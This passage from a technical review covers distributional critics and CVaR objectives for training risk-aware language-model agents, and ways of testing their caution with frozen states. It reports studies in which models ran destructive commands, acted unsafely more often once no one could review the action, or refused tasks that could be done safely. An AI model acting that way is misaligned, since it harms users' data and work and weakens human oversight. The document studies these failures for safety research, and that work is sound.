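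On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, a four-billion-parameter model scored 39.3 per cent with GRPO, 40.9 with PPO and 48.1 with MPO. Without the adjustment within turns, MPO scored 41.8. Correcting for shifts in the probability of whole turns instead of single tokens, a separate change, accounts for another 2.4 points of MPO's gain. On Automation Bench, GRPO scored 4.3, PPO 11.7 and MPO 13.3, so having a critic mattered more on those tasks than the choice between PPO and MPO. Ren and colleagues ran each setting once and reported the best checkpoint.

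*VETTA* also combines the two kinds of credit. In its main comparison, its method of combining them succeeded on 72.8 per cent of tasks, against 67.4 per cent with token-level credit alone. Simply adding the two signals gave 55.0 per cent, which was worse than using either one alone.

It is still better to calculate nested CVaR per turn than per token, but MPO shows that the critic can then divide the resulting credit among tokens.

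### Quantile critics in DVPO

Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *DVPO*, trained language models with a distributional critic. It has three output heads, each of which predicts 200 quantiles of the return at every token, and it averages their lists. DVPO then calculates an advantage for every quantile separately. For quantile j at step t,

Aⱼ(t) = r(t) + γVⱼ(t+1) − Vⱼ(t) + γλAⱼ(t+1),

where γ is the discount factor and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the calculation relies on actual rewards instead of the critic's predictions. The target for each predicted quantile is Vⱼ(t) + Aⱼ(t). The policy receives only the average of the 200 advantages.

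That last step removes the risk aversion. Averaging the equation over j gives PPO's usual recursion, with the mean of the quantiles as the critic's prediction. The policy therefore gets the same advantage as it would from a scalar critic predicting that mean. Suppose a command takes the agent from a state with a guaranteed return of 7 to one with a 10 per cent chance of −20 and a 90 per cent chance of 10. The mean is still 7, so the command's signal is zero, although conditional CVaR at α = 0.2 has dropped from 7 to −5.

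*Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (2026) shows how to keep the tail information. It computes CVaR from the critic's lower quantiles and adds a CVaR-based advantage to the ordinary one, so the command above would get a negative signal. The experiments used three small agents on a ten-by-ten grid. Because the method recalculates CVaR in each state, it can still fail to find the best plan under both static and nested CVaR.

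DVPO's recursion also gets the distribution itself wrong, because its loss compares predicted quantile j only with target quantile j. The table-by-table agent, for example, reaches a contested state in half of its episodes and then fails 20 per cent of the time. Only 10 per cent of all episodes fail, so the correct 0.15-quantile at the prompt is 1. In the contested state, however, the 0.15-quantile is 0. If λ = 0, the critic's targets for the 0.15-quantile at the prompt are 0 and 1 equally often, and its prediction settles on 0. The full list of quantiles then implies a failure rate of 20 per cent and a mean of 0.8, instead of 10 per cent and 0.9.

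The error disappears at λ = 1, where every position's target is the episode's actual remaining return. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), which is not about language models, avoids it even with bootstrapping. It compares each predicted quantile with independently sampled quantiles of the next state, which trains the prediction on the whole mixture of outcomes.

### What DVPO's and DFPO's results test

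Most of DVPO's critic loss is designed to shape the tails. One term matches the average of the lowest tenth of the quantiles to its target. Another penalises the critic if those quantiles are more spread out than their targets, and a third penalises it if the highest quantiles are less spread out than theirs. Zhu and colleagues want to shrink the lower tail because they regard much of it as noise from faulty rewards.

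They trained a phone assistant on multi-turn dialogues with an error-prone reward model, and GPT-4o graded the results against a rubric. In a follow-up, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *DFPO*, replaced the quantile list with a flow. The flow critic starts with a random number and moves it along a learned path until it becomes a possible return, so repeating this with new random numbers gives a sample of returns. These are the average dialogue scores, in per cent:

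| | DVPO test, shorter training | DFPO test, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.26 | 86.26 |
| GRPO | 28.75 | 27.82 |
| PPO | 85.20 | 61.55 |
| Distributional method | 86.79 | 87.31 |

GRPO collapsed, and so did PPO in the longer test. The distributional methods ended about where they started, with gains of 0.5 and 1.1 points over the untrained model. These results are good evidence that distributional critics protect a model from bad reward signals.

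They do not test caution about rare losses, which may call for the opposite treatment. Shrinking the lower tail makes sense if a very low score is probably a grading error. In the migration task, however, a return of −20 means the agent has destroyed data, so a critic that compresses the lowest quantiles understates the loss it should flag.

The ablations also suggest that predicting a distribution was not the main source of improvement. After training on science questions, PPO averaged 37.3 per cent over seven science and mathematics benchmarks. DVPO averaged 36.6 with the quantile loss alone and 39.6 with the extra loss terms. More than nine tenths of that increase came from two competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 problems. In DFPO, switching to flows added 1.7 points, while the loss term for tail risk added 0.03.

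### The entropic objective in Q♯

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned distribution more directly. It leaves the original language model, called the reference model, unchanged. A smaller model predicts the distribution of final rewards for each possible next token, assuming that the reference model finishes the response. Q♯ then uses these predictions to change the token probabilities.

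The objective is the expected reward minus η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, where η sets the price of departing from it. The best policy under this objective multiplies the probability of each complete response by exp(R/η) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Substituting that policy into the objective gives the best achievable value from any unfinished response, or prefix:

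V(prefix) = η · log E[exp(R/η) | prefix],

where the average is over the reference model's continuations. This is the entropic measure with β = −1/η. The reward distribution at each prefix is therefore exactly what Q♯ needs, and because the distribution does not depend on η, a user can change η without retraining.

The negative β makes the objective favour good outcomes instead of guarding against bad ones. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which one branch always earns 0.1, while on the other the reference model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. At η = 0.1, the first branch is worth 0.1 and the second is worth 0.70. Preferring the second branch is sensible for text, since the guided model can learn to choose the successful continuation every time.

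It would be a mistake if the five per cent came from the environment. An agent cannot choose to have a risky command succeed, so the command's true mean would still be 0.05. Zhou and colleagues assume that the chosen token completely determines the next state, which is true for a written answer but not for an agent whose commands get unpredictable replies.

The same predicted distribution could also be used to compute the average of exp(−βR) for a cautious entropic objective. But that distribution covers the reference model's continuations, while the risk an agent faces depends on its own later choices. Zhou and colleagues face a related problem in training, because the guided model visits prefixes that the reference model seldom reaches. They address it by having the guided model begin each response and the reference model finish it.

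With a one-billion-parameter critic, Q♯ raised Llama 3 8B's score on the school mathematics set GSM8K from 69.1 to 78.4 per cent, and Llama 3.1 70B's score on a harder set from 60.6 to 63.1 per cent. In validation tests, the distributional loss beat squared error by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on the harder set. But the rewards are 0 or 1, so the distribution is described by a single probability. The comparison therefore supports the distributional loss over squared error, but doesn't show that predicting a list of quantiles works better than predicting a scalar.

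### Full returns or bootstrapped targets

Q♯ trains its critic on actual final rewards. Wei et al. and Ren et al. do the same, even when the policy's advantages rely on the critic's predictions for later states. A full return is a noisy target, but it doesn't shift as the critic changes or pass on the critic's errors.

Full returns suit most of the risk objectives, but not nested CVaR, which depends on the next state's risk-to-go, and no episode reveals that value. A nested critic must therefore bootstrap from its own predictions at every turn, and a larger batch of episodes does not remove the bias this causes. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that this bias could hurt performance. In mathematics, GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped PPO from 1,024 responses per update, but at the largest batch size it only tied with the two less bootstrapped versions. In the control tasks, PPO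 lost almost nothing when it used the critic only as a baseline to subtract from the full return. A critic can be used this way for static CVaR but not for nested CVaR.

### Information hidden from the agent

During training, a critic can use information that the agent doesn't have. In the terminal experiments, Wei and colleagues gave the critic the hidden tests and the target state. The extra information does not bias the mean objective as long as it is independent of the agent's current action, given the information the agent has. For example, the critic's input could include whether another process holds a lock, but not the result of the command it is evaluating.

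The benefit was small in mathematics. At the last token, a critic given the reference solution explained 97 per cent of the variance in returns, compared with 53 per cent for a critic without it. Yet the validation accuracies of the models trained with the two critics never differed by more than 0.9 points.

If a critic has information that the transcript lacks, its average estimate of a tail measure can differ from the value calculated from the transcript alone. Suppose a migration returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the transcript leaves it equally likely that a backup exists or not. With a backup the migration always succeeds, and without one it fails 40 per cent of the time. The mean return is 0.8, whether calculated from the transcript or by averaging the two cases. Given only the transcript, the chance of failure is 20 per cent, so conditional CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0. A critic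 that can see whether a backup exists predicts a CVaR of 1 with a backup and 0 without one, which averages 0.5.

Such a critic is still harmless as a baseline. But if its CVaR is used in a bootstrapped target, the agent trains on a risk calculation that treats the hidden fact as already known. A designer who wants the agent to be careful until it has checked for a backup should give a nested critic only the agent's own transcript.

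### How few disasters the critic sees

Wei and colleagues pretrained their terminal critic on 16,000 episodes. A disaster that happens once in a thousand episodes would appear about 16 times in that data. Training for 200 updates with 128 episodes each would add about 26 more. Each disastrous episode supplies about thirty turns of training data, but those turns all share the same outcome, and the early ones may contain no sign of the disaster.

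Adding quantiles does not solve this. The lowest of DVPO's 200 quantiles is at the 0.5 per cent level, so if a state leads to disaster once in a thousand continuations, all 200 can be correct without reflecting the disaster. In DVPO's tests, raising the number of quantiles from 200 to 500 lowered average accuracy from 39.6 to 37.6 per cent. A critic that predicts a tail mean includes the rare disaster in its target, but it must still learn the disaster's size from very few examples.

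In some states a scalar critic already provides the tail. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that if the chance of getting less than the maximum return is below α, CVaR moves exactly with the mean. In that case

CVaR = M − (M − mean)/α,

where M is the maximum return. The clean state in the first migration example has a mean of 7 and a maximum of 10, so at α = 0.2 this gives 10 − 3/0.2 = −5, the correct value. In the tangled state, half of all continuations fall short of the maximum, and the formula gives −65 instead of −20. The formula also multiplies any error in the predicted mean by 1/α, so it needs an accurate critic.

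*Tail-Influence Sampling* also proposes a way to allocate a limited number of runs. The method estimates how much uncertainty about each step's outcomes adds to uncertainty in the final CVaR, and takes more samples where that influence is large. It is for evaluating a fixed agent, but a critic could use the same samples.

*FOCUS* (2026) already combines branching with a critic. It runs extra continuations from selected intermediate states and blends the results with the critic's earlier predictions to form new training targets. For agents that use tools, it suggests branching where the software condenses the transcript. *FOCUS* trains with squared error, so its critic learns a mean. A critic that estimates the tail instead would need a different loss and probably many more continuations per state.

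### Uncertain critics and random environments

A critic's predicted distribution should be wide when the environment, or the agent's own sampling, makes the outcome unpredictable. The critic can also be wrong because it was trained on too little data. More training data reduces this error but does not make an unreliable command any safer.

Training several critics and measuring how much they disagree gives an estimate of the uncertainty that more data could reduce. Suppose two of three critics predict that a command will certainly succeed, and the third predicts that it will fail half the time. The command may be perfectly safe or very dangerous, and sampling a few continuations from that state would help determine which. If all three critics instead predict a failure rate of one in six, the average prediction is the same, but more data would probably not change it.

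DVPO loses this difference when it combines its heads, because it averages the three lists position by position. The averaged list has 0.67 in the lower half and 1 in the upper half, so its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.67, although a return of 0.67 can never occur. Pooling the three predicted distributions instead gives a failure rate of 17 per cent and a CVaR of 0.17. DVPO also penalises disagreement between heads, which makes that disagreement less useful as a sign of ignorance.

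*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* uses an ensemble of critics for the reward and a single quantile critic for the random costs that the agent must limit. When the cost critic was trained with the ensemble's noisy method, its quantiles became unstable, its CVaR estimates were inaccurate, and the agent broke its safety limits.

### Tail risk in multi-turn agents

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to train a multi-turn language-model agent on nested CVaR or on the conditional CVaR of its intermediate states. The closest work is *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), which assigns a safety state to each step of an agent's workflow and models the transitions between states. It applies a spectral risk measure to sampled outcomes, limits the tail risk with a shared budget, and derives a safety strategy for each step from that budget. This budget constrains risk during the workflow,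 but it is not an objective in which each state's value depends on the risk-to-go of the next.

Static CVaR with a critic would be much easier to try, because PPO would need only capped returns and an estimate of the threshold. The terminal tasks that Wei and colleagues used would need changes, because their scores run from 0 to 1 and an agent that fails harmlessly can get the same 0 as one that wipes the disk.

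## Testing whether an agent is cautious in the right states

An agent can improve its tail return by doing less. In the sample of ten migrations with a mean return of 5.8 and a CVaR of −8, an agent that declined every task would have returned 0 each time. Its CVaR would be eight points better, even though it did nothing useful. A test of caution therefore has to measure what the agent still achieves. It also has to measure behavior within episodes, because whole-episode scores do not show where the agent was careful.

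### Mean and tail from the same episodes

The tester first runs the trained agent many times from the prompt and calculates the mean return and the CVaR from the same episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) does this for small agents that control simulated robots. Its tasks count safety violations as a cost separate from the reward, with a budget of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. The CVaR is the average cost of the highest-cost tenth of episodes, and a policy is tail-safe if that average is at most 25.

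A tail is called controllable at held return if at least one policy tried on the task is tail-safe and has a return comparable to that of a policy with a worse tail. The definition has no numerical tolerance for "comparable" because reward scales differ between tasks.

Tetteh and Fleming first evaluated five standard algorithms, all of which limit the mean cost, on three tasks in which a robot moves among hazards. The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. They then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on two of these tasks, in 38 training runs. One kind gave the agent its remaining budget as part of the state, much like a running threshold. Another used a critic that predicted 32 quantiles of future cost for every state and action. With all four, tightening the constraint drove the return towards zero and still left the tail far over budget.

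Finally, they compared their own method, OQ-SAC, with two standard ones on four navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks, in which a robot has to run without breaking a speed limit. OQ-SAC combines a quantile critic for costs with extra exploration. These are some of the results from the first and last stages:

| Task | Method | Mean return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
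| PointGoal1 (navigation) | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 (navigation) | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant (locomotion) | SAC-Lagrangian | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

The policies in the second and third rows met the budget on average, but their tails were more than five times over it. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three of the four locomotion tasks, but on none of the navigation tasks.

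The tail estimate does not seem to explain the success in locomotion. On two of those tasks, Tetteh and Fleming replaced the CVaR penalty with the average of the predicted quantiles, which is the predicted mean cost. The agents were still tail-safe in every run. However, the critic kept learning quantiles, so the experiment did not compare it with a scalar critic.

Their explanation is that an agent can control the tail only if it can often produce episodes that are both safe and successful. OQ-SAC earned high returns on HalfCheetah and stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes, but on PointButton1, a navigation task, it stayed within budget in only 7 per cent of episodes. Counting safe episodes is not enough, though. In a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94 per cent of episodes were within budget, yet the agent achieved almost nothing, with a mean return of −0.4, and was still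 dangerous in the worst tenth of episodes, where the mean cost was 116.

The evidence is limited because each tail figure for a trained policy comes from ten episodes, and most results come from three training runs. Every task with a controllable tail was also a locomotion task, so some other feature of those tasks could explain the results.

### What carries over from control tasks

In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) trained seven methods five times on each of five control tasks and counted how often a policy with an acceptable mean cost had high costs in the tail. Of the 175 final policies, 18 met the budget on mean cost but exceeded it on CVaR.

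That count is rough. Hou and colleagues designed an artificial cost with occasional spikes so that this gap could appear. They also ran only 20 test episodes per policy, so the worst 5 per cent was the single worst episode. A policy that goes over budget in 1 per cent of episodes would fail this tail test 18 per cent of the time, and one that goes over in 5 per cent of episodes would pass it 36 per cent of the time.

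The reporting rule also applies to language-model agents, since any return distribution can combine a good mean with a bad tail. The frequencies do not carry over, because costs in the navigation tasks build up over many steps, while a language-model agent can do all its damage with one command. A language-model agent can also often ask a question or hand back partial work, which a robot among hazards cannot do. Tetteh and Fleming tested their agents without random sampling of actions, but a language-model agent should be tested with its normal sampling settings, because a single sampled command can cause an accident.

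Their explanation also suggests sampling episodes from the starting model before training to see whether some are both safe and successful. If hardly any are, a better critic is unlikely to help.

### Freezing intermediate states

To see whether the agent stops at a dangerous command or at a harmless one, the tester needs frozen states:

1. Collect intermediate states from the agent's episodes, and build some rare ones by hand.
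2. Save the transcript and the environment for each.
3. Make a copy of each state with one fact changed, so that the right choice changes too.
4. Sample about 100 continuations from each state, with fresh randomness.
5. Record the agent's first decision and the final return of each continuation.
6. Compare the decisions with those that the training objective implies.

In the Prisma accident, for example, the pair would be two transcripts that differ only in the database address. A cautious agent runs the command on the disposable database and stops at the live one, while a timid agent stops at both.

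Different objectives can imply different choices. The next table uses α = 0.2 and takes its decisions from earlier examples, except in the first and third rows. A finished job returns 1 and a ruined job returns 0. Each row is a separate task, and the static column assumes that the lock appears in half of all episodes and the warning in 30 per cent.

| Frozen state | Mean return | Static CVaR | Conditional CVaR | Nested CVaR |
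|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lock has cleared, so carrying on always works; handing back returns 0.6 | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
| Forcing the lock works 90% of the time; handing back returns 0.6 | Force | Force | Hand back | Hand back |
| Forcing the lock works 40% of the time; handing back returns 0.6 | Hand back | Hand back | Hand back | Hand back |
| After a warning, continuing ruins 30% of jobs; abandoning returns 0.05 | Continue | Continue | Abandon | Abandon |
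| Before the start, with the same later risk; abandoning returns 0.05 | Start | Start | Start | Abandon |

An agent that always stops fails the first row, and one that never stops fails the third. The other three rows help identify which objective the agent has learned. The transcript must contain enough evidence for the agent to estimate the risks, such as a log of earlier attempts to force the lock. Otherwise the test measures the agent's ignorance instead of its caution.

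In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) built a language-model test along these lines. They cut off 157 recorded tool-use episodes either where a risk appears or just before the risky action, then changed one aspect of the situation at a time. In one edit, a computer due to be shut down at midnight is running an intensive-care monitor instead of video-editing software. They also made paired versions, one with a safe way to do what the user asked and one without. They tested 20 models on the resulting 1,249 items.

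The frontier models in the test acted unsafely in 27 to 40 per cent of items where the task could not be done safely, and in 5 to 7 per cent of items where it could. Open-weight models tuned for safety refused more often than other open-weight models, even when the task could be done safely. A test made only of dangerous states would miss these unnecessary refusals.

The edits also exposed failures that the original episodes did not. Shang and colleagues took 86 cases in which a model had acted safely and edited them so that nobody could review the action before it took effect. The model acted unsafely in 45 of the edited cases. An agent whose caution responds to its state should become more careful when nobody can catch a mistake.

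*AURA-Eval* evaluates only the next action, so it does not measure tail return. It uses a panel of language models as judges. In a validation sample, a larger panel's safety judgements matched human labels 79 per cent of the time.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) adds repeated sampling. For 200 episodes per model, it rebuilds a simulated doctor's context just before the final diagnosis and samples that last turn ten times. Most of the new diagnoses led to the same outcome as the original, but some did not. So even one turn from the end, a single continuation does not show every outcome a state can lead to.

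### How many continuations a state needs

Suppose that from a frozen state, the migration returns −20 with probability 0.02 and 10 otherwise. At α = 0.05, the true CVaR is −2. With 100 continuations, the estimate is the average of the five worst returns, so each −20 among them lowers it by six points.

| Disasters in 100 continuations | Estimated CVaR | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13% |
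| 1 | 4 | 27% |
| 2 | −2 | 27% |
| 3 | −8 | 18% |
| 4 | −14 | 9% |
| 5 or more | −20 | 5% |

The standard deviation of the estimate is about 8 points, and its central 95 per cent range runs from the best possible value to the worst. If no disaster occurs in 100 continuations, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability is still about 3 per cent. At that probability, the CVaR would be −8 instead of 10. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 point would take about 7,000 continuations from this one state.

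Fitting a normal curve to the returns can greatly understate risk. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* compared the rates predicted by such curves with the rates at which trained control agents actually exceeded their cost limits. In one environment, the predicted rate was too low by a factor of about two million.

Measuring the agent's choices takes far fewer continuations than estimating the risks. If it stops in 80 of 100 continuations, the standard error of its stopping rate is 4 percentage points. It therefore makes sense to build known risks into a sandbox, so that the tester can calculate the right choice exactly and use the continuations mainly to measure behaviour.

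### Perceived danger and accepted danger

An agent that runs a destructive command may have missed the danger, or noticed it and accepted it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two cases in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They tested six models and 100 people on flying a drone, triaging patients and investing money.

In the drone task, the model steers across a grid of 10 rows and 20 columns in a hidden wind. At each step it receives its position, its battery level, a map of the cells around it, and its last expected and actual movements. It replies with a move and a number from 0 to 100. After the flight, it rates how dangerous the environment was. Sun and colleagues measure caution by the Strategy Index, which is essentially

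log(share of up or down moves / share of moves towards the goal),

counted over the steps with wind. Eight up or down moves and four moves towards the goal give log 2 ≈ 0.69. Higher values count as more cautious.

Relating these decisions to the danger ratings over 100 flights gives each model an overall level of caution and a slope, which measures how strongly its behaviour changes with the danger it perceives. Five of the six models ranked in the same order of overall caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive drone pilot but the most cautious model in the other two tasks. The order of the slopes changed between tasks. Since the slope is closer than the overall level to state-dependent caution, a designer should measure it in the kind of task the agent will do.

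Although the drone task proceeds step by step, the analysis uses only one index and one danger rating per flight, and the model produces the rating with the flight's outcome available to it. The index may also partly measure detours around walls, because the wind pushes the drone only left or right and moving up or down does not counteract it.

The tester could turn this into a test of caution within an episode by freezing states. For example, the tester could save the state when the drone is beside a wall, once after signs of strong wind and once after signs of calm, and sample 100 next moves from each. The tester should ask for the danger rating in a separate copy of the state, so that answering cannot influence the move. A migration agent could estimate the chance of data loss in the same way. If its estimate is low before a dangerous command, it needs better predictions. If the estimate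 is high and the agent proceeds anyway, the problem is how it weighs the risk.

### Checking a distributional critic

Sampling continuations from a frozen state directly tests a critic that predicts the distribution of final returns. About 5 per cent of the continuations should end with a return below the predicted 5 per cent quantile, about 20 per cent below the 20 per cent quantile, and so on.

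Returns that take only a few values need more care. In the clean state of the first migration example, 10 per cent of returns are −20 and the rest are 10. The correct 20 per cent quantile is 10, because 20 per cent lies between the share of returns below 10 (10 per cent) and the share at or below 10 (100 per cent).

If the return is continuous and the estimate of a state's 5 per cent quantile is exactly right, between one and nine of 100 continuations from that state will fall below the estimate in 97 per cent of tests. Testing one state is therefore not enough to detect a moderate error. Pooling 40 states gives 4,000 continuations, of which 200 should fall below their state's estimate on average, with a standard deviation of about 14.

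But pooling can hide the error that matters most for state-dependent caution. Suppose half of the frozen states are clean, with a 10 per cent chance of failure, and half are tangled, with a 50 per cent chance. A critic that predicts a 30 per cent chance everywhere matches the pooled failure rate, but its prediction is 20 percentage points too high for clean states and 20 points too low for tangled ones. The tester should also check clean and tangled states separately.

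Some evidence suggests that quantile critics often fail such checks. In *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) compared critics' predictions with sampled returns from frozen policies, after removing any difference in the means. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the remaining error was about ten standard deviations of the returns for a standard quantile critic and about two for their own critic. Yet the two agents had similar mean returns, 2,019 and 2,187, so a good mean return is little evidence that a critic's distribution is right.

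For language models, *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) used predicted quantiles of the chance of success to decide when to stop sampling answers to mathematics problems. With ordinary quantile regression, accuracy on competition problems fell sharply when the stopping rule used quantiles above the 80 per cent level. The paper attributes this to poor calibration at the ends of the quantile range, and CVaR depends on one of those ends.

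A critic can rank actions correctly even when its estimates are imperfect. In a small task from *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two critics had tail errors of 1.3 and 5.3, and both led to the best policy in all six runs. A third, with an error of about 48, never did. The tester should therefore report the critic's calibration alongside the agent's choices.

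A tester cannot use final returns to check a critic for nested CVaR, because they do not reveal a state's risk-to-go. Resampling one turn from a frozen state shows whether the critic's values are consistent with one another, but consistent values can still all be wrong. The tester can compute the correct values only in a sandbox with known probabilities, by working backwards from the final turn.

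### A comparison that isolates the critic

To find out what a distributional critic contributes, a designer could train the same starting model in four ways, on the same tasks, with the same objective and the same number of generated tokens:

- **Group only:** whole episodes from the prompt.
- **Branching:** fewer whole episodes, plus continuations from saved states.
- **Scalar risk critic:** one predicted risk value per state.
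- **Distributional critic:** a full list of quantiles, from which the system calculates the same risk value.

The two critics should have the same size and training data, and the policy should receive the tail value from both. Zhu and colleagues' results cannot answer the question, because DVPO gives the policy only the average of its quantiles.

Static CVaR is the fairest objective to start with, since all four methods can train on it. Both critics would receive the running threshold as an input. A second round could use nested CVaR on tasks with three or four decisions, which are short enough to allow branching within branches. The scalar critic would then also output a quantile. The group-only agent would have to keep the static objective and serve as a baseline, because two agents with identical returns from the prompt can have different nested values.

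Hou and colleagues' experiments provide weak evidence that sampled episodes can compete with a quantile critic. Their CPPO method gives extra weight to the worst sampled episodes, while their QR PPO method uses a quantile critic for costs. CPPO had the lower average tail cost on four of the five tasks and the higher mean return on three. The evidence is weak because the gaps were often smaller than the variation between runs, and the two methods did not share all their optimiser settings.

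The main score in the four-way comparison would be how often each agent makes the implied choice in the frozen states, provided the agents' mean returns are similar.

| Result | Answer it supports |
|---|---|
| The group-only agent does as well as the others | This objective needs neither branching nor a critic |
| Branching beats the group, and the critics add nothing | Several continuations per state are enough |
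| The scalar critic beats branching, and the distributional critic ties with it | A critic helps, but need not predict a distribution |
| The distributional critic beats the scalar one, and its quantiles pass the check | Predicting the distribution helps |
| The distributional critic beats the scalar one, but its quantiles fail the check | The gain may come from a better training signal, not from accurate tails |
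| An agent stops more often in safe and dangerous states alike | The training produced timidity |

A tie between two agents is informative only if the test could have detected a difference. With 40 frozen states and 100 choices sampled from each, the sampling error in that difference is about one percentage point. Variation between training runs will probably be larger, so each method needs several training runs.
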